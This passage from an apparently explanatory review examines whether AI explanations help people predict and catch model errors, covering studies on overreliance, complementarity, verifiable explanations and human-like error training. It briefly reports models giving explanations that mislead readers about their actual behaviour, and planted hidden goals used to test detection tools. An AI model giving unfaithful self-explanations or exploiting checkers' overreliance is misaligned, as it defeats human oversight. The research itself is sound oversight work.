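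Across both tests, students without explanations correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs for film reviews and 71% for records of people's incomes. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income records, with a margin of error of about 9, but by only 1 point on the film reviews. None of the other four methods clearly improved accuracy for either type of data. Part of any improvement may have come from practice, because the students had seen every question before.

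An explanation can be true but unhelpful. In one case, the model had judged a review favourable, and the explanation was that reviews containing "bittersweet" usually got that result. The edited review had "teary" instead, so the explanation no longer applied. The model judged the edited review unfavourable, but only 7 of the 13 predictions made with the various explanations were right.

### Explanations written by language models

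For language models, researchers test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do, so a reader expects it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

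One test of an explanation is whether people can use it to predict how the system will answer other questions. *Precision* is the share of these predictions that are correct, and *generality* is the range of questions the explanation covers. In 2023, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and the ones people found more plausible were no more precise. The test is harder to apply to longer outputs, because a reader may be able to predict that a summary will mention an opening ceremony but not the summary's exact wording.

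Precision can also make an explanation look better than it is, because readers often guess correctly without one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it delivers 6 of a possible 20 points, a gain of 30%.

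The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from real records, such as those of two heart patients who differed in one or two respects. Five other AI models made the predictions. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the models tested, and from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes across subjects.

However, in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

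It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so the replacements provided about 90% of the original benefit. Apparently, any sensible account of the answer provides most of the benefit, but such an account is least likely to be right when the model has made a strange mistake.

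#### Can AI judges replace people?

AI predictors make it possible to run thousands of tests, but they don't use explanations the way people do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same kind of task to people and AI predictors. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI predictor by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. For 28 people, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

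The gains aren't directly comparable, because the people saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the judges' averages covered three models. The judges could apparently also decline to guess, so some of their improvement may have come from answering more often. But even on the questions that people answered, the judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A good score from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

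The judges' instructions matter too. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tell the judge not to assume that the model will answer correctly, even if the question looks easy. Without that instruction, a capable judge might solve the question itself and assume the model would reach the same answer.

### Why the measures disagree

An explanation can satisfy users without being faithful or useful. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the model gave its output, but higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated, yet they raised accuracy on income records by only 0.3 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting explanations in more fluent prose barely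 improved an AI judge's predictions, and that the information they contained mattered more.

Tests of saliency maps can produce conflicting results even when they don't involve users. Guided backpropagation failed the scrambling test but was the best method at highlighting the planted hospital tag, probably because the tag has sharp edges, which this method highlights whether or not the network uses them. A map can also respond to what a network has learned without being useful to the people who read it. SmoothGrad, which averages simpler maps over noisy copies of a picture, did change when the researchers shuffled the training labels. But the study with 200 people used SmoothGrad for its saliency maps, and even participants who had been warned did not reject the flawed model.

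*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest example of a conflict between simplified and real tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised.

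In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision with the help of two types of explanation, similar meals and lists of ingredients. They were right 64% of the time with either type, and 62% preferred the similar meals. In the real task, a different group judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Of those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, these people made the right decision 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with lists of ingredients. They did better with the explanations that most of them trusted less, and the simplified task had not revealed this difference.

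Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation when predicting the AI, but can ignore it when making their own decision. A small follow-up supports this. Eleven people did the real task while describing their thoughts aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found in 2021 that people who could predict a model didn't necessarily use it well.

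A researcher who had relied on the prediction test or on people's preferences would have missed the most important difference, which appeared only when the AI was wrong. But the experiment covered only one topic and two types of explanation, and its "real" task was an online exercise about pictures of food, so it doesn't show that prediction tests are useless.

### Do the tests include AI-specific errors?

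In the running example of 1,000 cases, the AI makes 25 errors that the person avoids. A random sample of 32 cases would include fewer than one of these errors on average. Hase and Bansal's test includes many more errors than a random sample would, but it doesn't separate errors only the AI makes from errors people also make. Mayne and colleagues describe their measure as an average that may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. An explanation method could score well on this measure and still mislead readers about every AI-specific error.

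Planted flaws are at least specific to the AI, since no radiologist would judge a child's age from a hospital tag. But researchers plant flaws they have already imagined and make them strong enough to appear reliably, so methods that work on these flaws may fail on natural ones. Hase and Potts trained models to give reasoning that helps a judge predict their answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

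Karvonen and colleagues come closest to testing explanations on errors that nobody planted. They ran several language models 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. After Claude renamed the inputs "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one. A hurried programmer might make the same mistake, but it is harder to imagine a person doing what one of the models did, which was to replace a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to another language.

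The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would substantially change the behaviour. It made these predictions from the conversation alone and with each of three tools that read the model's activations, one of which was a sparse autoencoder. On 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts, its AUC was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, so the tools didn't help. They didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them.

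Similar tools had helped investigators find planted behaviour, such as the hidden goal in an experiment by Marks and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviour is easier to find because it leaves traces unrelated to the conversation in the activations. The cause of a natural error is usually something in the prompt, such as a misleading name. The tools' output typically mentioned both the cause and the error but almost never connected them. For one tool, which describes activations in words, the output stated the link for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

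Even this test leaves out behaviour that appeared in fewer than 30% of a model's answers to a prompt, because such behaviour is hard to measure with 30 answers. It also favours errors with a clear cause that a single edit can reveal. An AI model decided what counted as unexpected, so nobody knows how many of the errors a competent person would also have made.

A test for AI-specific errors would mix cases that people get right and the AI gets wrong with similar cases that the AI gets right. Participants would predict which cases the AI will get wrong, before and after seeing explanations. At the rate in the running example, a person and the AI would both need to decide the same 4,000 cases to collect 100 such errors. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 cases, they would need to decide 10 million. Researchers could start with *Humanity's First Exam*, whose families of near-identical questions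 already pair failures with successes.

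## Do explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes?

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to catch its mistakes. To catch a mistake, a person has to notice that the AI's answer is wrong and replace it with a better one, without changing the AI's correct answers. Researchers test this by giving people an AI's advice, with or without explanations, and comparing their decisions with those of people and AI systems working alone. In most of these experiments, explanations have not made people better at telling good advice from bad, but they have helped when they made an answer easy to check.

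### How much a checker could add

In the running example of 1,000 cases, the person was right and the AI wrong in 25 cases, and the AI was right and the person wrong in 65. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the *opportunity* as the share of cases in which taking the person's answer would correct an AI error (here 2.5%), and the *risk* as the share in which it would replace a correct answer with a wrong one (6.5%).

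Someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would reach

AI accuracy + opportunity = 94% + 2.5% = 96.5%.

That is 2.5 points better than the AI alone. In general, perfect selection can improve on the better of the two by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

Choosing the right answer is harder in practice. The AI is right in 72% of the 90 cases where exactly one side is right. A checker who flipped a coin in those cases would lower overall accuracy to 92%. To do better than the AI alone, a checker would have to choose correctly in more than 72% of them.

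The overlap between errors matters as well as the accuracy figures. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, the AI would make about 54 errors that the person avoided instead of 25, and perfect selection would reach 99.4%. The errors that count against an AI working alone are therefore the only ones this kind of checking can correct, and an AI whose errors became more human would leave the checker less to do. (The calculation ignores the possibility that the two together find an answer neither would have reached alone.)

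A person and an AI show *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. *Overreliance*, accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, can prevent this, as can *underreliance*, rejecting the output when it is right.

### Most pairs do worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments on different tasks, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

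The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same experiment, people were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. If so, human checkers help least where the AI has the lower error rate, which is the situation in Weld and Bansal's diagram.

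Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference in these experiments, and neither did showing its confidence.

Most of the AI systems in that review were older and didn't generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results in 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53). Only 171 results also included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). The human checks on the agents' work were small, but the agreement with the earlier review is notable because the two reviews share almost no studies.

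In the newer data, people's scores improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't show that explanations helped anyone catch an error. The analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. When the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will also raise their score.

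### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), including the two creators of the error diagram, found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations only where the AI alone would have outperformed people using its explanations. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people would gain little by blindly agreeing with the AI.

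The study used 1,626 online workers and three tasks. In two, workers judged whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly favourable, and the AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly. The third used logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65%. Workers who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME had identified as influencing the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Workers earned a bonus for correct answers, and a larger one if they scored higher than they could have by simply following the AI.

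The pairs did outperform both the person and the AI working alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation did not significantly change accuracy on beer reviews, where it was 88%, or on the other two tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an argument for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

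Better explanations didn't solve this. Highlights chosen by a person were no more useful than those chosen by LIME. Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that explained the AI's two most likely answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one, and this design didn't address errors the AI made confidently.

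### A readable model with an odd case

Those explanations were post-hoc, and a model that people can read directly might help more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features of the apartment. Some participants saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

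As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model with its workings hidden.

The last apartment in the test was a trap. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, the predicted price was far too high. A competent estate agent would not value a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment that way. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, so transparency made this mistake harder to correct. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and prices scaled to the rest of the country. (They had invented the apartment, so it had no true price, but the model's error was clear enough.)

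Two further experiments suggest why. In one, people estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the other, some participants saw a red message above the apartment warning that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The message led people to move further from the model's price, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula again disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice that the apartment was unusual.

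The formula did help the researchers, who read it, noticed the large weight on bathrooms and worked out which apartments would expose the fault. Doctors could catch the asthma rule in the same way. Readability seems more useful to someone examining a model in advance than to someone using it to decide one case after another.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) account for these disappointing results by arguing that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A list of influential words describes how the model reached its verdict on a review, but a person still has to read the review to check whether the verdict is right.

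Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less effort than finding a route. Computer science has many such problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In the maze, the check can confirm the AI's claim but can't disprove it, since there may be another way through even if the AI's route crosses a wall.

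Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the machine's answer. In the five where it did, the person and machine together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but equally well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after the experiments were done and had to use some judgement about what counts as a check.

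On this account, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. A drawn route through the maze is a good check even if the AI found the exit in some other way. For the same reason, a perfectly faithful account of a model's reasoning may not help with a particular case, although it can still help people debug or audit the model.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the role of effort in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone. When it was wrong, the route it drew went through a wall.

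Seeing the route didn't reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes. It did in the largest, which had 50 squares along each side, because checking the line was much easier than solving the maze. Routes written out in words ("left, up, right") were tedious to follow and helped no more than having no explanation. In another study, overreliance fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they might gain from it, rather than accepting bad advice out of blind faith.

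In the most obvious version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue. None of the 15 people shown this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, and people wouldn't need to check a system that could mark its own mistakes, but the result shows that overreliance isn't inevitable.

Many important decisions cannot be checked this way, because no explanation can prove today that a defendant will reoffend or that a borrower will repay a loan. The method suits answers that people can confirm immediately, such as a factual claim supported by a quotation from a trusted source.

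### Making people think first

If people skip the check because it takes effort, a designer can also make it harder to skip. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw them immediately. For the others, the researchers borrowed an idea from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses can interrupt a hasty diagnosis:

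- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- People made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation straight away. But people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better without the AI.

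But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop them. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. And Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs made people less willing to accept correct advice too. In the running example, a checker who becomes more suspicious of everything may recover more of the 25 cases but lose more of the 65.

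### Checking language models

Language models add a difficulty because they can argue fluently for almost any answer. Shi and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether people can correct these models on tasks that matter for safety, using 3,957 items from eight datasets. Participants had to decide, for instance, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or whether statements about a country's customs were true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each item.

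Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were similar. A person also complemented either model better than the other model did. On the items the researchers held back for testing, choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for a person and a model.

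An opportunity of 12.7% isn't typical of AI in general. The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, since there is little to correct when a model is nearly always right. Many of the datasets they rejected were too easy for models.

Other participants answered the same items with AI assistance. One method showed them three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often people were right:

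| Assistance | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three answers (Sonnet)** | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| **Smaller questions (Gemini)** | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. If the assisted answers had replaced the unassisted ones, perfect selection between people's answers and Sonnet's would have reached about 72% instead of 78%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the second method had improved its human checkers, although they had become worse at correcting the model's errors.

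These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the change, because different people took part in each condition, in separate studies, and there is no record that the researchers assigned them at random. Each method also used a different model, so comparing the two rows can't establish which method is better. Still, people became more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were copying it.

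What people saw makes copying more plausible. In the questions about customs, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own. With the three-answer method, the list sometimes included the correct answer when Sonnet favoured a wrong one. People didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, but on the deception items they picked the correct one only 11% of the time when they chose from the list. The justifications may have made the wrong answers more convincing.

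For example, people had to choose the better of two nearly identical replies to a question about music and hormones, one of which ended by asking about a film. The person in the original conversation had preferred that reply, and all three unassisted people chose it too. Both forms of assistance included the objection that the film was irrelevant, and all six people who read it chose the other reply. The objection was sensible but drew their attention to the wrong thing. The film may have come up in an earlier part of the conversation that neither the models nor the raters could see.

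Shi and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by combining human and AI answers without asking people to judge the AI. A rule chose between the two answers, usually by comparing how confident each side was. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone. Confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for doing so with its own answers, and agreement among the three people had an AUC of only 0.64 for theirs. Deferral, in which a system hands selected cases to a person, depends on similar signals.

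Other recent work suggests that it matters what the model shows. According to Shi and colleagues, Rishub Jain and colleagues found in 2026 that people checking facts relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. This fits the argument about verification, because people can check the evidence themselves instead of copying a verdict. In a 2026 study by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, splitting a task into smaller questions helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

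### Are strange errors easier to catch?

An AI-specific error might be easy to catch because it looks absurd, or hard to catch because nobody is looking for it. No experiment seems to compare how often people catch strange and ordinary AI errors of equal importance, so the evidence is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's wrong answers generally lowered people's accuracy, but on book reviews it raised accuracy by about 5 points. Most people working alone had correctly judged the reviews the AI got wrong, so its mistakes may have been obvious. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and 30% of those judging books said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions. One stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. Obvious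 mistakes are only a possible explanation, and one that fits poorly with the paper's statement that people's and the AI's errors overlapped more on book reviews than on the other tasks.

People are also good at noticing some dangers that models miss. Among the more explicit robot instructions in the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone, without explanations, correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that people had accepted. But with AI assistance, people's accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% under one method and 84.9% under the other. Some people apparently overlooked dangers they would have noticed without the model's reasoning in front of them.

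The three-bathroom apartment supports the more pessimistic view. Its price was absurd, yet many people missed the problem until they read a message about where to look. A price, a date or a yes-or-no verdict rarely looks absurd by itself. Only someone who compared the record with the title page would notice the wrong date that GPT-4.1 gave a dissertation in the Oxford cataloguing study. A strange error is easy to catch if it looks strange in the output alone, but if people can see it only by comparing the output with the case, they have to study the case too, preferably before seeing the AI's answer.

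The AI's level of confidence may not alert people to its mistakes. On the robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked. A rule that chose the answer from whichever side was more consistent, the people or the AI, and chose the AI's answer in a tie, missed 39 corrections that people could have made to Sonnet's answers on unsafe tasks.

The problem is worse when errors are rare. The AI was wrong in about 16% of the reviews and 20% of the mazes, so participants had good reason to stay alert. In the running example, a checker would have to review 40 cases on average to find one error they could correct. If people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit, as the maze studies suggest, they will check less as the AI improves and be less likely to catch the errors that remain. If a failure occurs only once in 100,000 cases, a checker may never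 have had reason to imagine it before encountering it.

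## Can a system's errors be made more familiar or easier to predict?

People could check an AI's work better if they knew what kinds of mistakes to expect. Developers can train a model to see things more as people do, or correct its worst answers before anyone acts on them. They can also leave the errors strange but make them follow a pattern that users can learn. Each approach has had some success in experiments. But making an AI's errors more human has a drawback, because people can't correct mistakes they would make too.

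### Training image models on human judgements

Image models sometimes represent things as similar that people would not group together. One model represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to correct this by training models on human judgements of similarity (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

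The judgements came from people who had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. Collecting enough of them to train large models would be expensive, so the researchers built a "teacher" model to produce more:

1. They adjusted a large image model's internal description of each picture until it predicted people's choices, including how uncertain people were.
2. They used this teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into broad groups, then made new sets of three with two pictures from one group and one from another.
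3. The teacher estimated, for each set, the probability that each of the three possible pairs was the most alike.
4. They fine-tuned other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

For each set of three, the student minimises

Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. A further term penalises large changes to the student's weights, so that it keeps most of what it already knew.

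The researchers tested the student models on new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After training, the models agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more often than one person agreed with the rest (62%). They also became less certain about the sets that people took longest to judge. For these broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

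The training also reduced errors. ImageNet-A is a collection of ordinary photographs that models tend to misclassify and people handle better, so many of the models' errors on it are ones a person would not make on the same photograph. Every model became more accurate on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models also improved on test pictures from different subgroups than the training pictures.

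A model that makes fewer errors on such pictures may make errors that people wouldn't. It can agree with people about which pictures are alike and still mistake a cat in plain view for a dog. To find out whether the remaining errors resemble human ones, researchers would have to compare the model's wrong answers with people's, as Xu and colleagues did with distorted pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match with people may not be desirable.

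### Correcting the worst errors afterwards

Retraining a large model can be expensive. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates leave the model as it is and change some of its answers. Their pipeline tries to catch the errors they call "non-human" (confusing cats with dogs, or benign tissue with malignant) without knowing the right answer:

1. The original classifier gives every category a probability. The most probable category is its provisional answer.
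2. A second model looks at those probabilities and predicts whether the answer is wrong. If it predicts that the answer is right, the answer stands.
3. If the second model predicts an error, a third model predicts whether it is human-like or non-human. An answer with a human-like error stands, because the classifier's next guess might be worse.
4. If the third model predicts a non-human error, the pipeline switches to the most probable category on the other side.

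Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a Siamese cat a probability of 0.40 for beagle, 0.35 for Siamese and 0.15 for Birman, another cat breed. It answers "beagle", although it gives cats a higher total probability than dogs. If both later models flag the answer, it becomes "Siamese". Neither model processes the photograph, so the correction takes only a tenth of a millisecond.

| Test images | Non-human errors | Human-like errors | Accuracy |
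|---|---|---|---|
| **Cats and dogs (18,500)** | 1,843 → 1,702 | 2,437 → 2,435 | 76.9% → 77.6% |
| **Skin lesions (1,512)** | 220 → 145 | 94 → 105 | 79.2% → 83.5% |
| **Prostate tissue (2,122)** | 191 → 167 | 479 → 487 | 68.4% → 69.2% |

The skin lesions show the largest improvement, but all of it came from fewer false alarms. Correction reduced false alarms about benign lesions from 153 to 75, while the number of missed malignant lesions rose from 67 to 70. Avoiding 78 false alarms but missing three more malignant lesions is a gain only if a missed lesion is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. The three additional misses could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the pipeline caught more cancer. The prostate results are better in this respect, because the number of malignant samples that the classifier called benign fell from 136 to 115.

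A simpler method also achieved most of the pipeline's gain on skin lesions. The original classifier correctly classified 85.5% of lesions as benign or malignant, and the pipeline raised this to 90.4%. When Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained the same type of network to make only that distinction, it was right 89.4% of the time.

The definition of a non-human error fits medicine poorly. By this definition, 70% of the classifier's errors on skin lesions were non-human, but doctors also mistake melanomas for harmless moles. They may also call a doubtful mole suspicious on purpose, because an unnecessary biopsy is usually safer than a missed cancer. The medical results are therefore evidence about safety, but they don't show that the remaining errors are more familiar.

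Even with pets, the rule can be wrong in both directions. It counts mistaking a hairless Sphynx for a long-haired Persian as human-like because both are cats, though few people would make that mistake. It also counts any confusion of a cat with a dog as non-human, even when the photograph is too dark or blurred for anyone to be sure. Showing people the 1,843 photographs would reveal how many of these errors are specific to the AI.

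### Failures that follow a simple rule

An AI's errors can differ from human errors as long as users can learn when to expect them. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. A doctor could remember that a system fails for older patients with high blood pressure. Remembering that it also fails for young patients with low blood pressure would be harder, and working with a system that fails for such patients only some of the time would be harder still.

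They tested this with an online game in which workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so nobody could become good at the task, but workers could learn which objects Marvin got wrong. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting Marvin's advice was therefore worthwhile only if it was more than 80% likely to be right.

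Players earned more when Marvin failed on one type of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Even a simple pattern took time to learn. In one game Marvin always failed on small circles. The player first learned to distrust the red ones, then lost money on the blue ones, and took about half the game to realise that colour didn't matter.

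Consistency made an even clearer difference. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no others, players gradually learned what to do. When it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, players hardly improved, and only about half made the best choice in a typical round.

Players saw many errors and learned at once whether they had been right, so the game was easier in that respect than most real work. The researchers also left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players, which probably makes people look better at learning than they are. Language models may be closer to the version of the game that players couldn't learn, since the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* often failed one question and passed three nearly identical ones.

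Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its failures are easier to learn. That makes most sense when nobody can remove the failures. A developer who can describe an error in a few words may be able to correct it, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. If the AI lacks information that its users have, the developer may be unable to correct the resulting errors, and a simple warning is then the best alternative.

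### What people infer from a right answer

People use chatbots for so many tasks that they can't learn each failure separately. They have to judge from a few answers how a model will do on other questions, and their experience of other people can mislead them. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is more capable, but someone who sees it solve an advanced calculus problem will probably trust it with a basic one. If people use the first model only for arithmetic, they may get a smaller share of wrong answers from it than from the second.

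The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), a study that collected 18,972 examples of how people make such judgements. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including economics, law and logic puzzles.

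For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, they could be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football match, which made people more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, but it got that one wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

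To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate people's judgements. If b is the estimated belief that an answer will be right, the score for that answer is

b if it is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong.

They divided the total by the highest possible total. The number α represents how harmful mistakes are. At α = 1, a user would rely on a model if they thought it at least 50% likely to be right, and at α = 99 they would need to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at α = 1 (0.569) but the lowest at α = 99 (0.379).

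Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, but the evidence is thin. At α = 99, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The score at that setting also depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, so making fewer mistakes barely raises GPT-4's score. The low scores do show that people were poor at anticipating every model's errors. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, people's estimated confidence that it would be right averaged a little over 60%.

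These models date from 2023 or earlier, and participants judged an unnamed model after seeing a single answer. Regular users of a current chatbot may have a better idea of its weaknesses, at least until the chatbot changes.

### Updates that create new errors

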